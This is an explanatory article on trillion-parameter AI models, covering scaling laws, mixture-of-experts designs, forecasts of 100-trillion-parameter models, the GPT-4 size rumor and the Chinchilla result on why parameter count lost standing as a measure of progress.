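# Trillion-parameter AI models and the decline of parameter count as a measure of progress

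## What a parameter is, and why size stood for progress in 2020

The parameter count of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the number of adjustable values it contains. Between 2020 and 2023 it was the most quoted measure of progress in AI. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and people soon asked when a model would reach one trillion, ten trillion or 100 trillion, a figure they associated with the human brain. The measure lost much of its standing after engineers learned to add parameters that needed little extra computation and a 2022 study showed that most large models were too big for the amount of text used to train them. In 2020, however, it was a reasonable measure, because larger models tended to perform better and an influential paper gave people grounds to expect that this would continue.

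### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes in a piece of text and predicts what comes next. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) illustrates this with a film script in which someone asks an AI a question and the AI's answer is missing. A machine that could predict the next word could fill in the answer if someone added each predicted word to the script and fed the script back in, over and over.

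Language models predict tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In the influential paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about 1.4 tokens per word in their training text. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds these through many layers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, also called weights. In *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what’s a parameter?*, Heaven (2026) gives the usual description of them as dials and levers that control how the model behaves. Training sets their values, starting from random numbers and repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction would have made the right token more likely.

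Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 1.7 (with natural logarithms) means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 18%. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

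Engineers choose the number of parameters before training begins. Kaplan and colleagues showed that in the standard design, it is about 12 × the number of layers × the square of the width, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token. GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion parameters. Most of the model's few remaining parameters are in the table that turns tokens into numbers. Anyone with enough memory could set up a model of that size in an afternoon, but it would produce gibberish because parameters only get useful values through training.

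### Counting the computation

Researchers measure training in FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on two numbers.

A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. GPT-3 is dense, so its parameter count of 175 billion is both how many parameters it stores and how many it uses to predict each token.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides part of its network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model's size therefore has two measures, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters it uses for each token. A model with one trillion total parameters and 20 billion active ones takes up as much memory as any other trillion-parameter model, but it does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 20 billion parameters. Its sparsity, the share of its parameters it doesn't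 use for a given token, is 98%.

Active parameters set the cost of training. When the model makes a prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4. Hence the rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine performing a quadrillion operations a second would need ten years to do this. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23 because they start from the unrounded parameter count. They leave out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which they estimate are under 10% of the total for most models of this kind.

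The GPT-3 paper already included a table column for the fraction of parameters active on each token. The value is 1.0 for GPT-3 and 0.5 for Google's T5, because half of T5 processes the input text, the other half generates the output, and each token passes through only one of them.

### The scaling law of January 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and looked for a formula that would predict the loss. For models with ample data and long training they found a power law:

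L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding the token embedding table. Doubling N cuts the loss by 5%, and multiplying N by ten cuts it by 16%. The returns diminish, but very regularly. The trend held across six orders of magnitude in model size, with no sign of changing among the largest models.

The researchers also found that a model's shape hardly affected its loss. After they corrected for small differences in size, a wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48. This helped the reputation of the parameter count nearly as much as the previous result, because an outsider who knew N knew most of what mattered about a model's design.

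A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues worked out which split gives the lowest loss, which researchers call the compute-optimal split. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, which leaves data to grow as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be about 155 times larger, but the data only six or seven times.

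As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Kaplan and colleagues found a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for parameters (0.076). The same relative increase in data should therefore reduce the loss faster, provided nothing else is in short supply. Under a fixed compute budget, however, it matters how much a model learns from each token, and larger models learned more in these experiments. The best use of compute was therefore to train a very large model and stop early, with its loss still about 10% above the level where it would have settled. Researchers at the time usually trained until the loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that stopping early took 2.7 times the parameters but 65% less compute for the same result. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Researchers at DeepMind revised this advice in 2022, but for two years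 it was the best available.

Kaplan and colleagues doubted that their scaling laws would hold indefinitely. They had no theory of why the laws held, and they noticed that two of them would eventually contradict each other. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted from compute would at some point fall below the lowest loss that much data could support. They estimated that this would happen at roughly one trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Few of the people who later awaited trillion-parameter models seem to have paid much attention to this estimate.

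### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI's own models illustrated the case for size more vividly than any scaling exponent. GPT-1 (2018) had 117 million parameters, according to the explainer site Technically. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called it a "direct scale-up" of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. GPT-3, in May 2020, had 175 billion, over 100 times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier dense language model.

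Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, and gave all eight models the same 300 billion tokens, so the comparison was close to a controlled experiment on size. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with the number of parameters. It rose fastest when the prompt included a few worked examples, which GPT-2 had barely been able to learn from. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 with examples scored 86.4%, while the previous record was 68.0%. It did poorly on some other tests, such as ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The models were built and trained in almost the same way as GPT-2.

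In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the writer Gwern Branwen recalls that there was at first "much scoffing" at the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains, but that opinion reversed within half a year. By early 2021, size had become the normal way to introduce a model. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) introduces GPT-3 by its 175 billion parameters, compares it with GPT-2, and attributes its surprising behavior to the increase in scale. In the discussion reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), experts found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data, and several expected the trend to hold for models much larger than GPT-3.

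### Why the count was a fair yardstick

By the rule of six, a dense model's training compute depends on its parameters and its training tokens. If every developer uses about the same number of tokens, parameter count and compute rise together, so either can serve as a measure of the other. This was roughly true in 2020 and 2021. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the largest dense models of the period, most of which were trained on about 300 billion tokens, in line with Kaplan's advice and GPT-3's example. The last column below shows each model's training compute, calculated from the paper's figures using the rule of six.

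| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 |

Ranking these models by parameters gives the same order as ranking them by compute. (The rule is rough, and Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs.) A reader who knew only a model's parameter count could make a decent guess at how much compute had gone into it.

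Size could stand for progress only because of how labs usually trained their models, and there were already exceptions. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model, had only 355 million parameters but trained on 2 trillion tokens. One of the smaller GPT-3 models had more than seven times as many parameters but used about the same compute. Brown and colleagues pointed this out, and explained that they had followed Kaplan's analysis in training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical.

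### The brain and the 100 trillion mark

Measuring models by size invited comparison with the brain. Neurons signal to one another through junctions called synapses, which change as an animal learns, somewhat as parameters change in training. *An introduction to artificial neural networks*, from 2001, estimates that the brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with up to a few thousand synapses, for a total of roughly 100 trillion synapses. *Technically* calls synapses "the biological equivalent of parameters". The comparison predates GPT-3. *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, from February 2020, counted the neurons and connections in GPT-2 and questioned whether a model with a brain the size of an insect's could really master language.

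By this measure, GPT-3 was about one 570th the size of a human brain, a large gap but not an absurd one. Another increase by the same factor as from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have produced a model with 20 trillion parameters. Matching the brain's size would have taken about 6,000 times GPT-3's compute, based on Kaplan's exponent.

The target of 100 trillion was a round figure at the bottom of a tenfold range of estimates for the number of synapses in the human brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) gives 180 to 320 trillion and notes that researchers know the number of synapses much less precisely than the number of neurons. *More than MACs* (2025) gives a range of 100 trillion to a quadrillion, and *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) gives a quadrillion.

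A more serious difficulty is that a synapse and a parameter are different kinds of thing. A parameter is one number, which a dense model uses in a multiplication for every token. *A deep learning theory* likens a synapse to a small chemical factory. Learning can change the number and size of the packets of transmitter it holds, or the number and sensitivity of its receptors. A synapse also works partly by chance and in real time. *More than MACs* calls it "undoubtedly reductive" to equate all this with multiplying two numbers, but makes the comparison anyway for lack of a better one.

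No one knows how many parameters it takes to match one synapse, either. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cites an attempt to imitate the electrical activity of a single neuron of the most common kind in the human brain, which took an artificial network of about 1,000 units and hundreds of thousands of parameters. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) gives such a neuron 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. Together, these figures imply tens to hundreds of parameters per synapse, so a brain-sized model would need at least thousands of trillions of parameters. That may well be too high, since copying everything a cell does could take far more parameters than reproducing only what matters for thought.

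## Forecasts of 1, 10 and 100 trillion parameters, and the sparse models that met them

On February 22, 2020, a month after Kaplan's scaling laws appeared, Barnett (2020) asked users of Metaculus, a site where volunteers assign probabilities to future events, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026*. Such a brain-sized model would be almost 6,000 times as large as the largest language model at the time, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. Metaculus resolved the question Yes two years later, on March 28, 2022, when its users' combined forecast stood at 90%. ChatGPT was still eight months away, and the best language models had only hundreds of billions of parameters.

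It is unclear which model met the forecast of 100 trillion parameters, but there are two plausible candidates. Persia, a system for training recommenders, was published in November 2021, and its developers used it to train a model with 100 trillion parameters. The developers of BaGuaLu, a Chinese supercomputer project, reported that their system could train one with 174 trillion. Both designs leave most of the parameters unused for any given input. A Google language model with a broadly similar design had passed one trillion parameters in January 2021, and it is the best example of how little computation additional parameters could require.

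### How the Switch Transformer routes tokens

In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) set out to raise the parameter count while keeping the arithmetic per token constant. Encouraged by Kaplan's results, they guessed that adding parameters helps regardless of the total computation.

GPT-3 and nearly all other large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Fedus and colleagues replaced some or all of the feed-forward networks with sets of experts. The experts in a set have the same shape but different parameters.

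A small router chooses among them. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by a table of its own parameters, which gives one score for each expert, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The token goes to the expert with the highest probability, and the layer's output is

output = p × E(x)

where x is the token's list of numbers, E(x) is what the chosen expert makes of it, and p is the probability the router gave that expert. Multiplying by p looks like a detail, but the router couldn't learn without it. Picking a winner is all or nothing, which gives training no small adjustment to make, whereas p can go up or down a little. Earlier researchers, Shazeer among them, had thought a router needed to send each token to at least two experts so that it could compare them. One turned out to be enough, and it was cheaper.

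Experts sit on different chips, and Google's chips need to know in advance how many tokens each one will receive. Each expert therefore has a fixed capacity:

expert capacity = (tokens per batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With a batch of 1,048,576 tokens, 128 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 10,240 tokens. Any tokens over that limit skip the expert and move on to the next layer unchanged. This typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

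It would happen far more often if the router favored a few experts, so Fedus and colleagues added a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss:

penalty = 0.01 × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens an expert receives, and P is the average probability the router gives that expert. If 128 experts share the tokens evenly, the penalty is 0.01. If the router sends every token to one expert with a probability of 1, the penalty is 1.28, about as large as the loss on the text itself.

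Adding experts to this design adds parameters but almost no arithmetic, since each token still goes through only one expert per layer. A version with 64 experts matched Google's dense T5-Base in a seventh of the training time on the same hardware. But the gains from adding experts shrank quickly. Going from T5-Base's 223 million parameters to 1.1 billion cut the loss from 1.636 to 1.505, while roughly doubling the total from 7.4 billion to 14.7 billion cut it only from 1.432 to 1.427, about a third of a percent. By Kaplan's law, doubling a dense model cuts its loss by 5%, although the two losses come from somewhat different prediction tasks.

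### When the larger model was the weaker one

Fedus and colleagues built two very large models, of which only Switch-C passed a trillion parameters. It had 2,048 experts in every layer, but the network around them was narrow and shallow. Switch-XXL had a quarter as many parameters and used as much arithmetic as T5-XXL, the largest dense T5.

| Model | Parameters | FLOP per sequence | Loss after 500,000 steps |
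|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion | 1.043 |

Switch-XXL had the lower loss. It also did better on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, getting 89.6% of answers exactly right compared with 87.7% for Switch-C. Fedus and colleagues called the SQuAD gap a striking anomaly, because the two models predicted text about equally well. They suspected that the amount of arithmetic per token mattered. Switch-XXL did seven times as much by the figures above, though they put it at roughly ten times.

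Ranking these two models by parameter count would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Ranking all three by arithmetic per token would also have failed, since T5-XXL did seven times as much as Switch-C and had a higher loss. Parameters not used for a given token still helped, but much less than parameters used for every token.

Their value seemed to depend on the task. A partly trained Switch-XXL outscored T5-XXL by 47.5 to 42.9 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions it had to answer from memory, but lost by 87.5 to 89.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of harder language tests. Fedus and colleagues concluded that their design helped more with knowledge than with reasoning, which makes sense if experts mainly provide room to store facts. But the same model also raised the record on ANLI, a reasoning test, from 49.4 to 65.7.

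### Wu Dao 2.0

Google's Switch Transformer held the record for parameter count for less than five months. On June 1, 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0, a 1.75-trillion-parameter model that handled both text and images. The Global Times reported that it had broken the record. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion parameters*, described the competition as a race and wrote that at least the lab's ranking members saw it that way.

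BAAI did publish the software behind the model, a system called FastMoE for training mixture-of-experts models on ordinary graphics chips (GPUs). Zeta Alpha (2021), which interviewed two of FastMoE's authors, noted that both the paper and the code were public. Wu Dao's claimed abilities are harder to assess. Analytics India Magazine relayed claims that it had beaten the best previous results on nine benchmarks and could predict the shapes of proteins. But according to TechEngines (2021), it was CogView, a separate "sub-model", that outperformed OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, so at least some of the results weren't evidence about a network with 1.75 trillion parameters.

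BAAI seems never to have released Wu Dao 2.0 or a paper that measured it, so outsiders could not check how many parameters it used per token, how thoroughly BAAI had trained it, or whether it was any better than a model a tenth of its size. Tsinghua University, where the project's leader, Jie Tang, was a professor, later released *GLM-130B*. It had 130 billion parameters, less than a thirteenth as many as Wu Dao 2.0, but anyone could download it and reproduce its results on more than 30 tasks.

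*Trillions of Parameters*, a review of 2021 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters still led the language leaderboards. The company expected trillion-parameter models to replace them in time.

### Ten trillion parameters in ten days

Alibaba reached ten trillion parameters in October 2021. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang et al., 2021) describes a model with 48 layers and 10,240 experts in each layer. Each expert had about 20 million parameters, for a total of just over ten trillion. Alibaba trained the model on 512 Nvidia V100 GPUs in about ten days.

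They did this by training the model in two stages. In the first, all 48 layers shared a single set of parameters, so the model needed about a forty-eighth of the memory and each training step took 14 seconds. In the second, they copied that set into every layer and trained the copies independently. Each step then took about 180 seconds, because most of the parameters no longer fitted on the GPUs and had to be moved to and from ordinary memory. If those timings held throughout the 15,000-step run, only about 4,000 steps can have come from the second stage, so the ten-trillion-parameter model had closer to 200 billion distinct parameters for most of its training.

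A V100 can do at most about 125 trillion operations a second, so 512 of them could have done no more than about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in ten days. That is less than a fifth of the computation needed to train GPT-3, yet the model had 57 times as many parameters. By the standards of 2020, it would have made no sense to train so large a model with so little computation.

Lin and colleagues reported how well M6-10T predicted its training corpus, and it learned faster per example than their earlier model with one trillion parameters. They left open whether it would do better at actual tasks, and said that adapting such large models to tasks would be difficult. They fairly described their contribution as making the training efficient.

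### Persia and BaGuaLu

Recommenders, which choose the videos or advertisements a person sees, had been growing separately. Facebook had one with 12 trillion parameters in 2021. Nearly all of these parameters are in lookup tables, where each user, video or advertisement has its own row of numbers. To make a prediction, the system fetches the few rows it needs and passes them to a small neural network. A longer table needs more memory but hardly any more arithmetic. The parameter count is therefore more like the size of a database than the size of a brain, though the size is useful because a service with hundreds of millions of users and billions of videos has to store information about many individual habits.

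*Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for training such models at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Its largest model had 100 trillion parameters in lookup tables and 12 million in its neural network, which is a tenth as many as GPT-1 had. The team reached 100 trillion by adding random, invented IDs to a public set of 44 million advertising records. At 128 numbers per row, the tables had about 780 billion rows. With only the real IDs, the same task needed 540 million parameters.

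To test capacity, Lian and colleagues rented 64 GPUs and 30 servers with 12 terabytes of memory each from Google. Training ran as fast with 100 trillion parameters as with 6 trillion. They did not report the 100-trillion-parameter model's accuracy, which would have meant little because the IDs were invented. The largest model they tested on a real task had 2 trillion parameters and predicted how Kuaishou's users would respond to videos. It was as accurate as one trained by a slower standard method.

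In *BAGUALU*, Ma, He, Qiu and their colleagues (2022) tested China's new Sunway supercomputer by adapting mixture-of-experts training to run on more than 37 million of its processor cores. They trained models with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10^18 operations a second, fast enough to do all of GPT-3's training arithmetic in under four days. They wrote that the system "has the capability to train" models with 174 trillion parameters, which they compared to the number of synapses in a human brain.

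The South China Morning Post reported that the team had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, although the team had claimed only that its system could train one. The newspaper listed self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and chemistry among the model's potential uses. Ma and colleagues' summary gives sizes and speeds, but does not say how long any model was trained or report any test of what a finished model could do. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) describes a system that uses 12,288 GPUs and runs about twice as fast, but the model it trains is smaller, with 423 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active.

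### A correct answer to the wrong question

Ma presented BaGuaLu on April 5, 2022, eight days after Metaculus resolved Barnett's question, although conference papers often circulate before the talks. Persia had been public for four months by then. Yes was a defensible answer because Persia was a deep learning model by the normal use of the term, and training had adjusted its 100 trillion parameters. One could still object that BaGuaLu trained for only a few steps on invented data, and that a lookup table like Persia's is an odd thing to call deep learning.

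The question wasn't very informative. In February 2020 a model with 100 trillion parameters implied an enormous amount of computation, and Kaplan's laws suggested that this much computation would produce a much better model. Anyone who forecast Yes for that reason was right only because engineers had found a way to add parameters without the computation. They still scored well, but someone who forecast Yes expecting AI to stagnate while supercomputer teams chased records would have scored at least as well.

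Forecasters later tried to repair the measure by counting only dense models, which use all their parameters on every input, so that the count would again reflect the amount of computation. Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) opened ten months after the original question closed and had the same deadline. Forecasters put the probability at 28% at one point in 2025 and 15% at another. The deadline has passed, and no such model is known to exist.

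Computing power was not the only obstacle to a dense model with 100 trillion parameters. Training one on no more text than GPT-3 would take 6 × 10^14 × (3 × 10^11), or 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative cites an estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. At least one developer therefore had enough compute to train such a model but used it differently.

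Metaculus' *If and when this graph is extended to 10^14 parameter models trained* (May 2021) came closer to what people wanted to know. It specifies 100 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of data, and it asked forecasters whether the model's improvement would have slowed substantially by then. They put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. A lookup table could not settle this question, and training a dense model at that scale would take about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, over 100 times the estimate for Grok 4. The question stays open until 2037.

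Other forecasters continued to predict parameter counts. In March 2022, Metaculus users began to predict the size of BAAI's next model in *How many parameters will the latest version of the Chinese Wu Dao* (2022). The median forecast in 2025 for the largest model of any kind before 2030 was about 1,000 trillion parameters, according to Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020). Someone who rented enough memory could reach that size now, but it may never happen if nobody chooses to try.

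Manifold, where people bet with play money, had its own version of Barnett's question, *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists by the end of 2025*. One trader named M6-10T as the record. Another asked whether merging 1,400 copies of Meta's Llama 2 into a single mixture of experts and briefly training the result would count, and was told it would if it reached 100 trillion. Traders still put the chance as low as 6%, years after Metaculus had resolved nearly the same question Yes, so they seem to have had something quite different in mind. In another Manifold market, *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence*, traders gave a 72% chance that a model with under 10 billion parameters would rival humans in science and mathematics before 2030.

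Training compute is harder to inflate cheaply than parameter count, and forecasters have increasingly turned to it. The RAND question is whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. But compute questions have their own weaknesses. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and depended on an official finding. Metaculus annulled it on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that had set the same threshold for reporting.

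Forecasting questions about parameter counts are now hard to resolve because the leading American companies don't publish the number. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters* requires confirmation from OpenAI, Microsoft or someone who worked on the model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without disclosing its size, and in May 2026 the market was still open, at 93%. When a trader asked how to count the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, the answer was that the market would use whatever number an OpenAI employee or a journalist chose to report.

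## The 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4 rumor and the Chinchilla result, 2021 to 2023

Most people who heard of 100-trillion-parameter models did so through a rumor about GPT-4. The rumor began in August 2021 with a man whose company sold hardware for models of that size, and it reached its largest audience in January 2023. By then, researchers at DeepMind had shown that a model that large would waste most of its computation unless its developer trained it on thousands of times more text than laboratories were using.

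### How the rumor spread

In August 2021 Cerebras, which makes each of its chips from an entire silicon wafer, announced that a cluster of 192 of its computers could handle models with up to 120 trillion parameters. In VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021), chief executive Andrew Feldman said the industry was already moving past a trillion parameters and Cerebras was extending the limit a hundredfold.

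Feldman told Wired in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* that Cerebras had tested its system only with synthetic parameters, since no model of that size existed. He also said, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters ..."

Feldman had an obvious interest in such a model, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an investor in Cerebras. Altman was more careful in the same article, though he thought OpenAI could make much more progress on current hardware. When Wired asked whether a GPT 100 times larger would necessarily be smarter, he said it was hard to be sure but he was optimistic.

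In September 2021 the writer Alberto Romero published an article headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters—500x the Size of GPT-3". He later explained his mistakes in *GPT-4*, an apology in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. He had dropped Feldman's "about" from the headline and changed "several years" to "a few years". He couldn't check the claim, but he took it at face value and thought he had something like a scoop. The article drew about 100,000 views, mostly through Google, and by his account it was at first the only source for the figure besides Wired.

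Altman denied the figure soon afterward in a question-and-answer session at an online meetup called AC10. He asked the audience not to repeat what he said, but his remarks leaked. Romero waited until April 2022 to publish a correction, which drew about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original article. He also added a notice to the original and repeated the denial in November 2022.

The rumor kept spreading anyway, because ChatGPT came out at the end of that month and millions of people wanted to know what would follow it. They found charts that showed GPT-3 as a small circle beside an enormous one for GPT-4. Two of the posts Romero reproduced had five million views between them. One widely shared tweet, from January 11, 2023, said GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters and make ChatGPT "look like a toy".

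Altman finally dismissed the claim publicly that month in an interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC. According to Futurism, he called it "complete bullshit" and said of the anticipation for GPT-4 that "people are begging to be disappointed and they will be". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the charts on January 20. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reported the rumored size inconsistently, as 10 trillion in its summary and 100 trillion in the tweet it quoted.

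Romero probably gets more blame than he deserves. Feldman had presented the number as something he learned from OpenAI, and the charts spread fastest when the correction was easiest to find. Even with the correct number, the charts would have been flawed. As The Decoder pointed out, they used parameter count alone to suggest how capable the model would be and left out how much text it would learn from.

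### The Chinchilla experiments

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text, a question Kaplan and colleagues had studied two years earlier. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

The Chinchilla team first trained models of fixed sizes, using four different training lengths for each size. For each level of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss, then measured how the size of the best model changed as compute grew.

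They also trained models of many sizes under each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Within a budget, larger models were trained on less text. Plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget, and the lowest point is the best size for that budget. Smaller models are too small to make good use of the text, and larger ones are too large to have learned enough from the little they saw.

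Finally, they fitted a single formula for the loss to all the results.

The three methods found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, whereas Kaplan had found 0.73. Model size and training text should therefore grow at about the same rate. A laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text, instead of putting most of the increase into size, as Kaplan had advised.

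In practice, the Chinchilla rule comes to about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3 and Gopher used one or two. It also stresses that the rule minimizes only training compute, so a developer who expects heavy use of a model has reason to make it even smaller and train it for longer.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion on Gopher, DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model. Their methods put the best size for Gopher's compute at 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a model at the top of that range, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of Gopher's 300 billion. Training Chinchilla took about as much computation as training Gopher.

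| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions from memory, five examples given) | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.8% | 79.2% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and worse on four. Its average score beat the 63.4% that 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023, over a year later. Because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it needed about a quarter of the memory and arithmetic to run.

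The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla's developers used a newer training algorithm, which helped it somewhat, and its training text was four times as large, so it was more likely to contain test questions. They therefore put more weight on tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench, where they were less concerned about leakage. They also had only these two comparable runs at large scale. But if size mattered as much as people thought, a fourfold disadvantage should have been very hard to overcome.

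Two 2024 papers offer explanations for why Kaplan's experiments had led to such different advice. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes the gap mainly to Kaplan's use of very small models and his exclusion of the token embedding table from the parameter count. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, attributes it to the computation in the last layer, the length of the warmup at the start of training, and optimizer settings that need to change with model size. After correcting for these, Porian and colleagues got excellent agreement with Chinchilla. They also found that the way the learning rate declines during training, the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues had favored, was not essential.

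### The rumored GPT-4 in Chinchilla's formula

The formula from the third method makes it possible to estimate what a 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4 would have achieved:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Making the model larger reduces only the second term, so once that term is close to zero, adding parameters barely lowers the total loss.

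The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Suppose that OpenAI had built a dense model with 100 trillion parameters and trained it on 300 billion tokens, as it did GPT-3:

L = 1.69 + 0.007 + 0.251 = 1.948

For Chinchilla, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937

The giant model has about 1,400 times as many parameters and takes about 300 times as much compute to train, yet its loss is slightly higher. By these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would still have a loss of 1.941.

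The constants themselves turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original results from a chart in the paper by reading the position and color of each dot, and fitted the formula again. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by about 13%. The software that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. The choice of constants changes which model comes out ahead:

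| Constants | 100 trillion parameters, 300 billion tokens | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.948 | 1.937 |
| As published, before rounding | 1.921 | 1.921 |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.956 | 1.974 |

With the refitted constants, the formula predicts that the 100-trillion-parameter model's loss would be only 0.018 lower than Chinchilla's, a smaller gap than the 0.026 it predicts between Chinchilla and Gopher. The model would have matched Chinchilla at about 2.2 trillion parameters, so the other 98 trillion would have improved it very little.

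These calculations extrapolate far beyond the data. The largest model in the 400 runs had 16 billion parameters, and the rumored model would have had more than 6,000 times as many. It would also have had only 0.003 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly below 0.4. Runs in that range had much higher losses than others with similar compute, for reasons nobody has explained, so the formula may well underestimate the rumored model's loss.

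The assumption of 300 billion tokens may be unfair, since Kaplan's rule would have called for about 3 trillion at this size. With the published constants, that lowers the loss to 1.83, clearly better than Chinchilla's. But a model with 4 trillion parameters trained on 75 trillion tokens would use the same compute and reach a loss of 1.76.

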